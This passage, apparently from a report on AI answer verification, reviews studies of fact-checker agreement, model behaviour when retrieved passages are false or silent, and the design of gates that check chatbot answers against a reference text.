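The two checkers agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so raw agreement is 90%. Each called 85% of the claims supported, so by chance they would both say "supported" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of claims and "unsupported" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, for a total of 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. If each had called half the claims supported and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

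At least one of the two checkers would stop 20 of the claims in the table, but both would stop only 10. Those 20 claims are the most useful part of the table for a gate.

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a common convention that a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two checkers, and people interpret them in much the same way.

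### The dispute over professional fact-checkers

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions about future events. They think both habits rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and so leave no room for genuine political debate.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had sampled outlets that don't check facts regularly. Amazeen also pointed to the consistent agreement among the main American fact-checkers on television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's table *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in ads from the same two campaigns and shows 95% to 100% agreement, depending on which fact-checkers are compared.

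Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, argued that shared political bias would explain agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. The argument is logically sound, for the same reason that two copied sources are weak confirmation, but it isn't evidence that fact-checkers are biased. Fact-checkers can also agree by chance. If two of them each rate 95% of the same set of claims inaccurate, they will match on about 90% of the claims even if their verdicts are unrelated.

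Later comparisons found less agreement. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Matching claims appendix for “‘Fact checking’ fact checkers”*, Chloe Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Two raters compared the titles by hand and found 77 claims that both organisations had checked. The organisations gave the same verdict on 49 of them (64%), according to Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*.

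PolitiFact's scale runs from True through Half True to False and Pants on Fire, while the *Post* awards up to four Pinocchios, so anyone comparing them has to decide which grades correspond. A 2017 draft of Lim's study, which was published in 2018, made headlines by reporting that 14 of 70 claims received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), whose writer had run a fact-checking site that uses ratings, pointed out that no claim got the best grade from one organisation and either of the two worst from the other. Lim had split each five-step scale in two, so neighbouring grades near the middle counted as opposites, as happened in at least seven of the 14 cases.

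Amazeen had instead treated all degrees of inaccuracy as one category. If PolitiFact called a claim Mostly False and the *Post* gave it Two Pinocchios, the ratings would count as an agreement under Amazeen's method but a contradiction in Lim's draft.

### Snopes and PolitiFact

Lee and colleagues' main study, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), compared PolitiFact with Snopes, an American site that checks rumours and viral posts. It covered 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles from January 2016 to August 2022. A program matched claims by the words they shared, with rarer words counting for more. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 Snopes claims, and 521 of those (69.6%) had the same rating. The team then read the 228 pairs whose ratings differed.

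| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses extra categories, such as Miscaptioned and Satire | 98 |
| The two concentrated on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact was about a column in which Ben Carson wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both checked whether Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

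The figure of one contradiction in 749 pairs may overstate agreement, because the review looked only at pairs with different ratings. When the team tested its program on Lim's hand-matched claims, only 75% of the pairs it proposed were real matches. If the same held here, about 187 of the 749 pairs were different claims. The review found 57 of these, and most of the other 130 or so would be among the pairs with identical ratings. Two unrelated claims can easily both be rated False, since both organisations give that rating to most of the claims they check.

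The 59 differences of focus also matter more than the phrase "minor rating differences" suggests. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both knew that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The two organisations agreed on every fact but published different verdicts. Uscinski and Butler raise roughly this objection to combining several facts into one rating.

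Some of the agreement isn't independent, either. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False" and cited the Snopes check.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, similarly found that fact-checkers agreed more on whether Donald Trump's statements as president were false than on how false they were. On 109 statements, PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s grades correlated at only 0.45. For example, Trump's claim to have won awards on environmental protection got the *Post*'s worst grade, but PolitiFact called it Half True because he had received an award for donating land. The team reports near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but the *Post*'s list contained only statements it had already judged false or misleading. A better test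 was to look on that list for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had called True or Mostly True, and only one was there. This is decent evidence of agreement because the *Post* had tried to cover everything Trump said, although the *Post* may have missed some of the other 63.

All these comparisons cover only claims that two organisations happened to check. Only 6.4% of Snopes' claims had a match at PolitiFact, so nobody knows whether a second checker would have agreed on the other 94%. Popular claims that attract several fact-checkers may also be more plainly false than the rest.

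### Experts given the same claims

Researchers can avoid that problem by giving everyone the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected as worth checking. All three gave the same label to 49% of the articles, two agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. Kappa was 0.38. The accuracy scores they gave correlated less well on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69).

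Joseph and colleagues gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with the same ten summaries of medical trials. In the final round, after hours of meetings to refine the instructions, kappa for the verdict was 0.12. This figure covers only five claims, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", including all five verdicts on three of the claims. At least 68% of the pairs of verdicts on the same claim must therefore have matched. Kappa is still low because it corrects for chance agreement, and experts who use one label 80% of the time would match on about 65% of pairs by chance.

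Experts could disagree because a claim was vague or because they judged its severity differently. For example, one poster had read that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems but didn't say how quickly it should work. If the claim is that it works within days, it is false, but one expert could call that a small exaggeration and another a harmful promise. The experts often accepted each other's explanations as valid even when they had chosen different labels.

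In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such disagreement with a strict rule. Specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. They were told to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. Alpha was still only 0.39. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the rule. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and the experts could reasonably differ on how many states must say so, and how openly, for the claim to count as true.

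### Models compared with fact-checkers

When experts disagree this much, a model can't match all of them. In Allen and colleagues' data, a model that always gave the most common verdict would match a randomly chosen fact-checker on only about 80% of articles. Some tests still treat a single organisation's rating as the right answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for instance, scores 15 models on whether they predict PolitiFact's label, so a model that gave Snopes's ratings would lose marks wherever the two organisations disagree.

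A fairer comparison uses the fact-checkers' agreement with one another as the benchmark. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts from X. The professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3, an older version of X's chatbot, agreed with them 57.9% of the time. These similar rates don't show that the model was as accurate as the professionals. The rates could be the same even if the professionals differed only on borderline posts, while the model judged some of those well and got a few clear ones badly wrong.

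Wilde and colleagues compared an AI judge with their experts' final labels and found that it rejected too many claims. But senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Other studies also report wrong rejections by automatic checkers, such as the 35% that Amatya and colleagues found. In some of these cases, the checker may only have been stricter than the people grading it.

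### Claims in chatbots' answers

Agreement is higher on simple biographical facts. Zhao and colleagues' three annotators, university students with full internet access, all agreed on 685 of 786 claims (87%), with a kappa of 0.77. The researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements and attributed 24% to annotators' mistakes. Most of the others came from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different standards of strictness. For example, the claim that *City of Men* is a TV series is true of the series but not of the film with the same name. If those 50 are typical, careful annotators could still disagree on about 77 of the 786 claims, or one in ten.

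Zhao and colleagues treated the annotators' majority vote as the right answer, and their automatic checker agreed with it on 89% of claims. The checker disagreed with the majority on 84 claims, fewer than the 101 on which the annotators had split. Among checkers that agree with the majority this often, one may score a few points higher than another only because its strictness is closer to the majority's.

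People also disagree about what counts as one claim. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative texts into single facts. Two people applied them to three documents, and seven language models applied them to 800. The lists of facts varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. They differed most on how finely to split sentences with "and" or "if", and on whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. Three documents are too few to measure human disagreement reliably, but the researchers' example, "The dog was brown and very tall", shows the problem. If the dog was brown but short, a checker that counts one fact scores the sentence at 0%, and a checker that counts two scores it at 50%.

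### Consistent verdicts and true ones

High agreement shows that checkers apply a rule in the same way, but it doesn't show that the claims they accept are true. Careful annotators would all agree that Wikipedia supports the false claim about *Kick* and its several awards, because a sentence there states it.

Wilde and colleagues' results show that agreement depends heavily on the rule annotators follow. Experts using a detailed flowchart agreed far better on whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha 0.72) than other experts did on whether a claim was true (0.39). The flowchart settles many hard cases in advance, so the higher agreement doesn't show that neutrality is more objective than truth. Wilde and colleagues concede that the flowchart's rules are debatable.

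Removing borderline cases also raises agreement. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies by whether Grok had called a post true, false or mixed, or had declined to judge. Kappa was 0.76 overall, but 0.97 on the 72 replies that both had sorted as true or false. Nearly all the disagreement was over which replies counted as "mixed". These scores measure agreement about what Grok answered, not whether Grok was right.

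A gate should therefore handle borderline claims differently from clear-cut ones. If a passage flatly contradicts a date, the gate can reasonably withhold or replace the date. For the Ramesses claim, it would be better to show the user what the articles say about defending Egypt and leave the judgment open. The fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica already publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of a label, according to *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study based on interviews with fact-checkers. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test set for automatic fact-checking, replaces labels with scores from −1 to +1, where 0 means full uncertainty. It scores a claim's truth separately from whether the claim leaves out crucial context, so a claim can be rated both true and misleading instead of "half true".

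An operator could find borderline claims by running a strict check and a lenient one, such as the two tiers AWS offers, and picking out the claims that pass only the lenient one. Keeping that group small enough to be useful is difficult. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

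## When the reference contradicts the model or says nothing

When a gate finds no support for a claim, the corpus either conflicts with the claim or is silent on it. The corpus conflicts with a claim if one of its texts and the claim can't both be true, and it is silent if none of its texts bear on the claim. If a chatbot says a museum opened in 1987, an article that dates the opening to 1989 conflicts with the answer, while an article on the museum's paintings is silent on it. FActScore labels both cases "not supported", but they are different kinds of evidence.

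### When silence counts against a claim

Silence counts against a claim only as far as the reference would have mentioned the claim if it were true. Let m be the chance of such a mention, and assume for simplicity that the reference never states the claim if it is false. Then

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − m)

Suppose a chatbot drafts two claims about a physicist, that she won a Nobel Prize and that she kept a parrot. Each is 80% likely to be true before anyone checks (odds of 4 to 1), and her encyclopedia article mentions neither. Let m be the probability that the article would mention a claim if it were true. The article would almost certainly mention a Nobel Prize, so m is perhaps 0.98, and the probability that she won one drops to about 7%. Hardly any article would mention a parrot, so m is perhaps 0.05, and the probability that she kept one only drops from 80% to 79%. A gate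 that blocks both claims is probably right about the prize, but the article's silence is no good reason to block the claim about the parrot.

Silence is weaker evidence against a claim because the gate checks only the passages its search returns. If the search finds the right passage four times in five, m for the prize falls to 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.78, and the claim is still 46% likely after the search finds nothing. An article saved in June can't mention a prize awarded in October, so m is 0 and the article's silence is not evidence against the claim.

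When Howard Simons of the *Washington Post* had misgivings about the story of the eight-year-old heroin addict, he asked how to prove a negative. One way is to look where the boy ought to be. Police searched the city for seventeen days and had a reasonable chance of finding him, so their failure to do so was fair evidence against the story. Old articles about heroin in Washington that never mentioned him would not have been evidence against it.

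### The same questions with different passages

Several researchers have measured how models respond when a passage contradicts them or doesn't address the question, by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the accompanying passages. The models in these experiments read the passages before answering, whereas a gate compares texts afterwards, but a gate that rewrites answers depends on the same kind of reading.

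*In RAG We Trust?* tested a small version of Llama 3.1, the model that did about six points worse with clean retrieved text than with none. When instructed to answer only from three true but irrelevant passages, it declined all 147 times, even though it got 83.7% of the same questions right with no passages and instructions to use its own knowledge. The 147 runs cover only 37 different questions, though, and the six-point gap is imprecise because the instructions changed along with the text.

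The same study also altered some passages to state something false. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with clean text, it no longer answered 36% correctly when one passage was false, 54% when two were, and 72% when all three were. Of the answers that repeated a false detail, 58% also declined to commit, so a refusal to answer didn't show that the model had rejected the false text.

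*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on 532 questions, with instructions to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the time. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the time on average, usually with that wrong answer. Asking them to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the figure only to 37.8%. This makes sense, because a fluent false passage does contain enough information to answer the question.

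Setiawan then had each model answer from memory as well, and withheld the answer when the model was reasonably confident in a remembered answer that disagreed with the passages. This cut how often the models answered when given misleading passages to 13.3%. But when the passages were good, it also withheld about half of the answers that the models would otherwise have got right. The models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory, so the remembered answer was probably wrong in many of the disagreements. In another version, a separate program compared the passages with the remembered answer. It withheld fewer right answers (31%) but accepted a false passage when the model's memory contained the same mistake.

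False text can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) put 100 questions, mostly about common misconceptions, to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and kept those that each model answered correctly from memory. After reading three false passages, GPT-4o got 56.8% of its remaining questions wrong and Llama 56.3%. For instance, the answer for the number of neurons in the human brain changed from 86 billion to 97 billion.

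The models also lost 37.8% and 41.7% of their right answers after reading passages from Wikipedia, so their losses with false passages don't show that a false reference overrides correct knowledge more often than not. GPT-4o lost 28 of 74 right answers with Wikipedia and 42 with false passages, a difference of only 14. Yigit-Sert suspects that the automatic search often returned incomplete passages, and the confidence ratings fit that explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive, and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with false passages than with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia ones must therefore have averaged below 0.4, so most of them were hedged. Many were probably closer to "the passages don't settle this" than to a false statement.

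*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) compares different kinds of damage to a reference. It tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects under 15 conditions: no documents, clean documents, an unsorted mixture, and four kinds of damaged documents at three levels of severity each. The table averages the results over the three levels.

| Correct answers (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
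|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic text added | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numbers mistyped | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Right answer replaced by a wrong one | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Mixture | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

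The near-perfect scores with clean documents mean little, because each clean document states which option is correct. With false documents, Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen scored 4.5 points higher than Opus without documents but 45 points lower with false ones, so a model's own knowledge is a poor predictor of how well it resists a bad reference.

Three of the models did better with documents from the mixture than with no documents, even though about 79% of the documents the search returned were damaged. This result is less reassuring than it first looks, because most of the damaged documents were still useful. Only three of the 13 versions of each document replaced the right answer. The other ten still pointed to it, sometimes next to a contradiction.

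The table also lets us estimate roughly how often documents must be clean for a model to benefit from them. Suppose every question comes with either clean documents or documents that give a wrong answer. Opus would do better with the documents than without them if at least 16% of the questions had clean ones, and Llama if at least 21% did. DeepSeek would need 54%, Sonnet 73% and Qwen 76%. Opus needs so few because it resists false documents, and Llama because it gets few questions right without documents.

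### Instructions that decide the conflict in advance

An operator can tell a model which source to prefer, and may do so without meaning to. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) collected 3,629 questions about news events and had a model write a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each. Their baseline instruction let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. A stricter instruction told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain.

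On events from before the models' training ended, the stricter instruction did worse with both false and true passages. All five models accepted false answers more often, with GPT-5.1's rate rising from 42.7% to 74.8% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 33.9% to 87.0%. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, nearly always because it abstained. When asked which caucus two members of Congress, Greene and Gosar, had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini under the stricter instruction accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from a false passage and abstained when a true passage gave "America First Caucus".

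The problem seems to come from giving the passage priority, not from asking for a check. Lai and Huang also tested five models on 902 questions about later events, telling them to put the passage first without checking anything. The models accepted about 97% of the false answers, more than under any other instruction. Adding the check lowered the rate in every model.

When the instruction warned that the passage might mislead and told the models to trust their own knowledge first, they recovered 82% to 99% of the right answers on older events that the stricter instruction had displaced. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. But this instruction can help only when the model has something to recall. On the later events, the models answered at most 10% of questions correctly without a passage, and o4-mini accepted three-quarters of the false answers despite the warning.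 The passages named no source, so the models could judge them by little other than plausibility. All of these models have successors, so the direction of the effects matters more than the percentages.

### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

A rule that preferred the passage lost correct answers about old events, and a rule that preferred the model's memory helped little with new ones. Pham and Tran argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) that better wording won't solve this, because any rule fixed in advance must fail in some cases.

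Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a withheld answer 0. If an answer is right with probability q, releasing it scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. The system should therefore release its most probable answer when q is above one half and withhold it otherwise.

Now take any fixed rule, such as "always follow the reference". It has some average score S₁ on questions where the reference is right and another, S₀, where the reference is wrong. If the reference is right on a share r of the questions, the rule's overall score is

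S(r) = rS₁ + (1 − r)S₀

which is a straight line in r. Someone who knew r could pick the best rule for that value, so the best possible score at each r is the height of the highest line there. The highest of a set of straight lines traces a convex curve, one that can bend upwards but never downwards, and no single line rises above it. A rule that is best for a reliable reference and not for an unreliable one falls below the curve as the reference gets worse, however carefully its designers tune it. The argument assumes that settings differ only in how often the reference is right, and not in what its mistakes look like.

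The size of the disagreement between a model and a reference doesn't show which one is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the reference, and relies more on the reference the more they differ. If a model puts 90% on 1987 from memory and 90% on 1989 after reading an article, the two sets of probabilities are equally far apart whichever year is correct, so AdaCAD relies on the article just as much when the article is wrong.

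Pham and Tran checked this on questions that came with a wrong reference. AdaCAD's measure of disagreement was almost the same on average when the model's own answer was right (0.375) as when it was wrong (0.367). The measure was somewhat higher for wrong references than for right ones, so it has some use as a warning that a reference is wrong. But using AdaCAD to settle the conflict did harm. On 267 questions where the model was right and the reference wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% when the same model read the reference without it.

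By Bayes' rule, the odds that the reference is right rather than the model are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The prior odds compare how often each is right when they conflict, which depends on the reference and on what users ask. The evidence must be something that would differ depending on which of them is wrong, such as how confident the model is in its answer.

In this worked example, a model answers half of the questions with high confidence and gets 95% of those right. It answers the other half with low confidence and gets 45% right. The reference is right on 80% of each half. Its errors are independent of the model's, and when both are wrong, their answers differ.

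Out of 100 questions where the model's confidence is high, its answer conflicts with the reference on 24. The model is right in 19 of those conflicts, the reference in 4 and neither in 1. Out of 100 questions where the model's confidence is low, they conflict on 64. The reference is right in 44 of those, the model in 9 and neither in 11. So when they conflict, the system should use the model's answer if its confidence is high and the reference otherwise.

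The decision depends on r, the share of the time the reference is right. If the reference is right only half the time, neither the reference nor the model is right in more than half of the conflicts where the model is unsure, so the system should withhold its answer there. If the reference is right 99% of the time, it is right in 83% of the conflicts even where the model is sure.

| Score per 100 questions | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.99 |
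|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the reference | 0 | 60 | 98 |
| Always follow the model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Withhold on every conflict | 35 | 56 | 69 |
| Decide from r and the model's sureness | 56 | 75 | 98 |

The scores in the first three rows lie on straight lines. Withholding the answer in every conflict never releases a false answer here, but it is never the best choice either, because a wrong answer loses no more points than a right one earns. If a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a right one earns, the system should release an answer only when q is above k/(k + 1). With k = 4, the threshold is 80%. At r = 0.8, the model is right in 79% of the conflicts where it is sure, so the system would withhold even those answers.

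### The GRACE experiment

To test the theory, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions that each come with a reference list of facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Each list has four versions. One contains the fact that answers the question, one lacks it, one has a wrong fact in its place, and one has both the right and wrong facts. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The question and the model's unaided answer stay the same across versions, so any change in the score comes from the reference.

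Their own system has the model write down what it recalls about the question six times before it answers. A small trained program estimates how likely each recalled item is to be true, partly from how often it recurs. The model then reports separately what the reference contains and what it recalls. A second trained program picks an answer or withholds one, using a value of r that the operator sets.

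Over all four versions, this method scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, the larger of the two models, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively. The table shows Qwen's scores for different mixtures of right and wrong references, with r set to the true share. In plain reading, the model just reads the reference and answers, while Astute RAG starts from the model's memory.

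| Share of right references | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | −50 | −30 | 3 | 37 | 57 |
| Astute RAG | −4 | 4 | 16 | 28 | 35 |
| Best existing method at that share | −1 | 4 | 16 | 39 | 59 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 24 | 30 | 37 | 51 | 62 |

Most of the gain comes from having the model write down what it knows first. On questions Qwen could answer unaided, it answered correctly only 8% of the time when it simply read a wrong reference, but 67% of the time when it had written notes.

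The gains shrink as the reference improves, and with 90% right references the lead is too small to distinguish from chance. They also vanish in three other tests. On a set of harder GRACE questions, where the references were right and the models knew little, the system only tied with plain reading. On Housing Statute QA, 1,000 yes-or-no questions about American housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time from memory, and the system scored 2.0 against 11.4 for plain reading. And on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained deliberate errors, the system scored −29.1 with Llama, well behind the −9.5 of a method that ignores the document entirely. (With Qwen it tied for first place there.)

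The ClashEval failure is a reason for caution about the "evidence" half of the argument. The program that picks the answer was trained on GRACE's lists of facts. On ClashEval's prose, it estimated an average 49% chance of being right for answers that were right 18% of the time. An earlier version of the system also did much worse than existing methods on another outside test, and the GRACE scores come from questions that Pham and Tran used during development. The theorem is therefore better supported than the system, which needs reliable estimates and may have to be retrained for each kind of text to produce them.

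The system also does poorly on facts that change. On questions about company owners, chief executives and heads of government, it lost 16 points with Qwen when the reference was right, most likely because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead of a current document.

### What an editor would do with the same conflict

An editor with an unconfirmed report has roughly the same choices as a gate, but can also send someone to find out more, which a gate usually can't do. The editor therefore loses much less by withholding. Holding a story for a day while a reporter makes calls often does little harm and may make the story stronger. When a gate withholds an answer, the user gets nothing and no further checking happens. Setiawan's models lost half of their right answers this way.

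Following the reference makes sense for a settled fact such as a birthplace, but less so for breaking news. An editor shouldn't trust the newspaper's files over a reporter at the scene of a fire that started an hour ago. Following the model is like printing what a well-read colleague remembers. An editor might do that if the colleague has a good record on the subject, but not for last week's events, about which Lai and Huang's models could recall almost nothing.

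The BBC guide's rule is to state both figures when organisers and police disagree about the size of a crowd. Pham and Tran's system can likewise give both the reference's answer and its own. Asked which award John Steinbeck received, with a reference that wrongly gave the Alabama Hall of Fame, it attributed that answer to the reference and added that, to the best of its knowledge, he had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the reference was wrong, plain reading by Qwen produced a wrong answer without a warning 69% of the time, compared with 11% for the two-part answers. The right answer appeared in 64% of the two-part answers and 3% of the plain ones.

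The system warned of a conflict in 77% of cases where the reference was wrong, but also in 13% of cases where the reference was right. If those rates held for a reference that is right 95% of the time, about three-quarters of all warnings would be about a correct reference, and users might well learn to skip them. Pham and Tran measured only what the answers contained, not whether anyone reads the warnings or acts on them.

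Models don't reliably give both accounts from memory when sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree and put them to 32 models without documents. The best model gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and usually gave just one on the rest. A gate that needs the second account will therefore often have to find it in the corpus.

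One of their questions is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. She was baptized on the later date. A good editor would explain the discrepancy, whereas a gate that printed the two dates side by side would make a settled question look open.

When the reference doesn't cover a claim, the model's version is the only one available, so the choice is between withholding it and releasing it with a note that the reference doesn't cover it. An editor in this position would ask whether other outlets ought to have the story. The editor should hold a report that a bridge in the middle of a city has collapsed if no other outlet has mentioned it after two hours. If the report is about a private meeting, it matters little that other outlets haven't reported it, and the editor can run it with the source named. A gate could follow the same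 rule by withholding the claim that the physicist won a Nobel Prize, which the reference ought to mention, and releasing the claim about her parrot with a note. The note needs careful wording because readers may take "unsupported" to mean "made up".

### When the answer has to follow an agreed text

Strict deference to the reference makes most sense where the text settles the question. Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot how many days of leave the company gives. The handbook lists 25, but the model, trained on text about thousands of other employers, tends to answer 20. That may be common elsewhere, but it is wrong here. The handbook is very unlikely to be wrong about its own terms, so r is close to 1, and in the worked case no rule then does better than always following the reference.

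The model's knowledge is also least useful here, because much of it concerns other companies, other states or earlier versions of the law. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave a Medicaid limit for Massachusetts that was correct for Missouri. The Housing Statute QA result also supports this. When Pham and Tran raised r from 0.25 to 0.99, which made their system rely more on the statutes, its score with Qwen rose from 2.0 to 8.8.

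There are also practical reasons to defer to the handbook. Two employees who ask the same question should get the same answer, and if that answer is bad, somebody is responsible for the handbook and can change it. Nobody can look up or amend what a model remembers. The model should also decline to answer when the handbook doesn't cover a question. Refusing all 147 times is a poor result for general knowledge, but a company would want that here, because an answer from another source would look like company policy.

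An AI that defers to a reference text still needs the right text. The current French tax code gives the wrong amounts for earlier years, and an EU directive without its corrigendum can give the wrong retention period. If an employee handbook promises less than the law requires, an answer that begins "Under the handbook" is still accurate, but it would be false to present the handbook's terms as everything the employee is entitled to.

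The evidence for deference is thin because it comes from one set of yes-or-no questions and mostly from one model. Reading is a separate problem. Even plain reading scored only 11.4 on the housing questions, where a perfect score is 100. Some of that shortfall arose because the search didn't always return the relevant statute, but a model can also misread the right law when it has it.

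## Designing a gate and measuring whether it helps

An operator has to choose a gate's settings for each kind of question, because a gate should follow the reference text for questions about an employee handbook but often shouldn't for questions about breaking news. The newsroom rules suggest six settings.

| What an editor does | Setting in a gate |
|---|---|
| Asks for more when more is at stake | A cost for each kind of error, which fixes how probable a claim must be before release |
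| Asks how the source knows | Trace each passage to its origin, and count origins instead of pages |
| Tries to disprove the story | A second search, worded to find passages that contradict the claim |
| Names the one source there is | Release the claim with its source and status in the same sentence |
| Approves exceptions personally | One named person who can overrule the gate and whose decisions go on record |
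| Corrects errors in public | A corrections log in which every entry changes the stored text and reopens answers that relied on it |

### How much evidence each setting has

Adjusting a gate to the stakes is based more on arithmetic than on journalism. The gate should pass an answer only if its probability of being right is at least k/(k + 1), where k is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) sets k at 4 for business chatbots, which puts the threshold at 80%. For the dose of a drug, k might be 99 and the threshold 99%. But a gate's score isn't a probability, so a grounding score of 0.7 on AWS's service doesn't mean that 70% of such answers are true. To find out how many are, an operator has to check many answers that scored about 0.7.

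A stricter check also rejects more right answers than a test on easy questions suggests. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a checker that passed 86.7% of the right answers to school maths problems, 60.8% on competition problems and 25.0% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It passed no more than 5.2% of the wrong answers on any of the three sets.

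The wording of the check matters too. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran two checks on 900 answers that people had already labelled for support. Of these answers, 302 (33.6%) contained something unsupported. An elaborate check, which also judged whether the answer met the request and covered the topic, let through 291 of the 302. A model of the same size that only had to decide whether the evidence supported every factual assertion let through 41. The simpler check cut the unsupported share of released answers to 9.3%, but it released only 66.9% of the supported ones.

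Deciding which claims are serious still takes judgment, and the examples from newsrooms mostly show that judgment going wrong. Woodward sorted stories by the risk of a lawsuit, and he classed the fabricated story "Jimmy's World" as low-risk.

Good evidence supports tracing origins for simple lists, such as the bookstores' author data, but none of the studies described above measured how much it helps a gate that checks prose. The evidence for searching for refutation is even weaker, since it comes from one preliminary trial by Liu and colleagues.

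The argument for applying that second search to the user's question is better. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added one false detail to each question about the day's news. Four leading chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on questions without the false detail. With it, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but got 55% of the answers right, so noticing a false detail did not ensure a correct answer.

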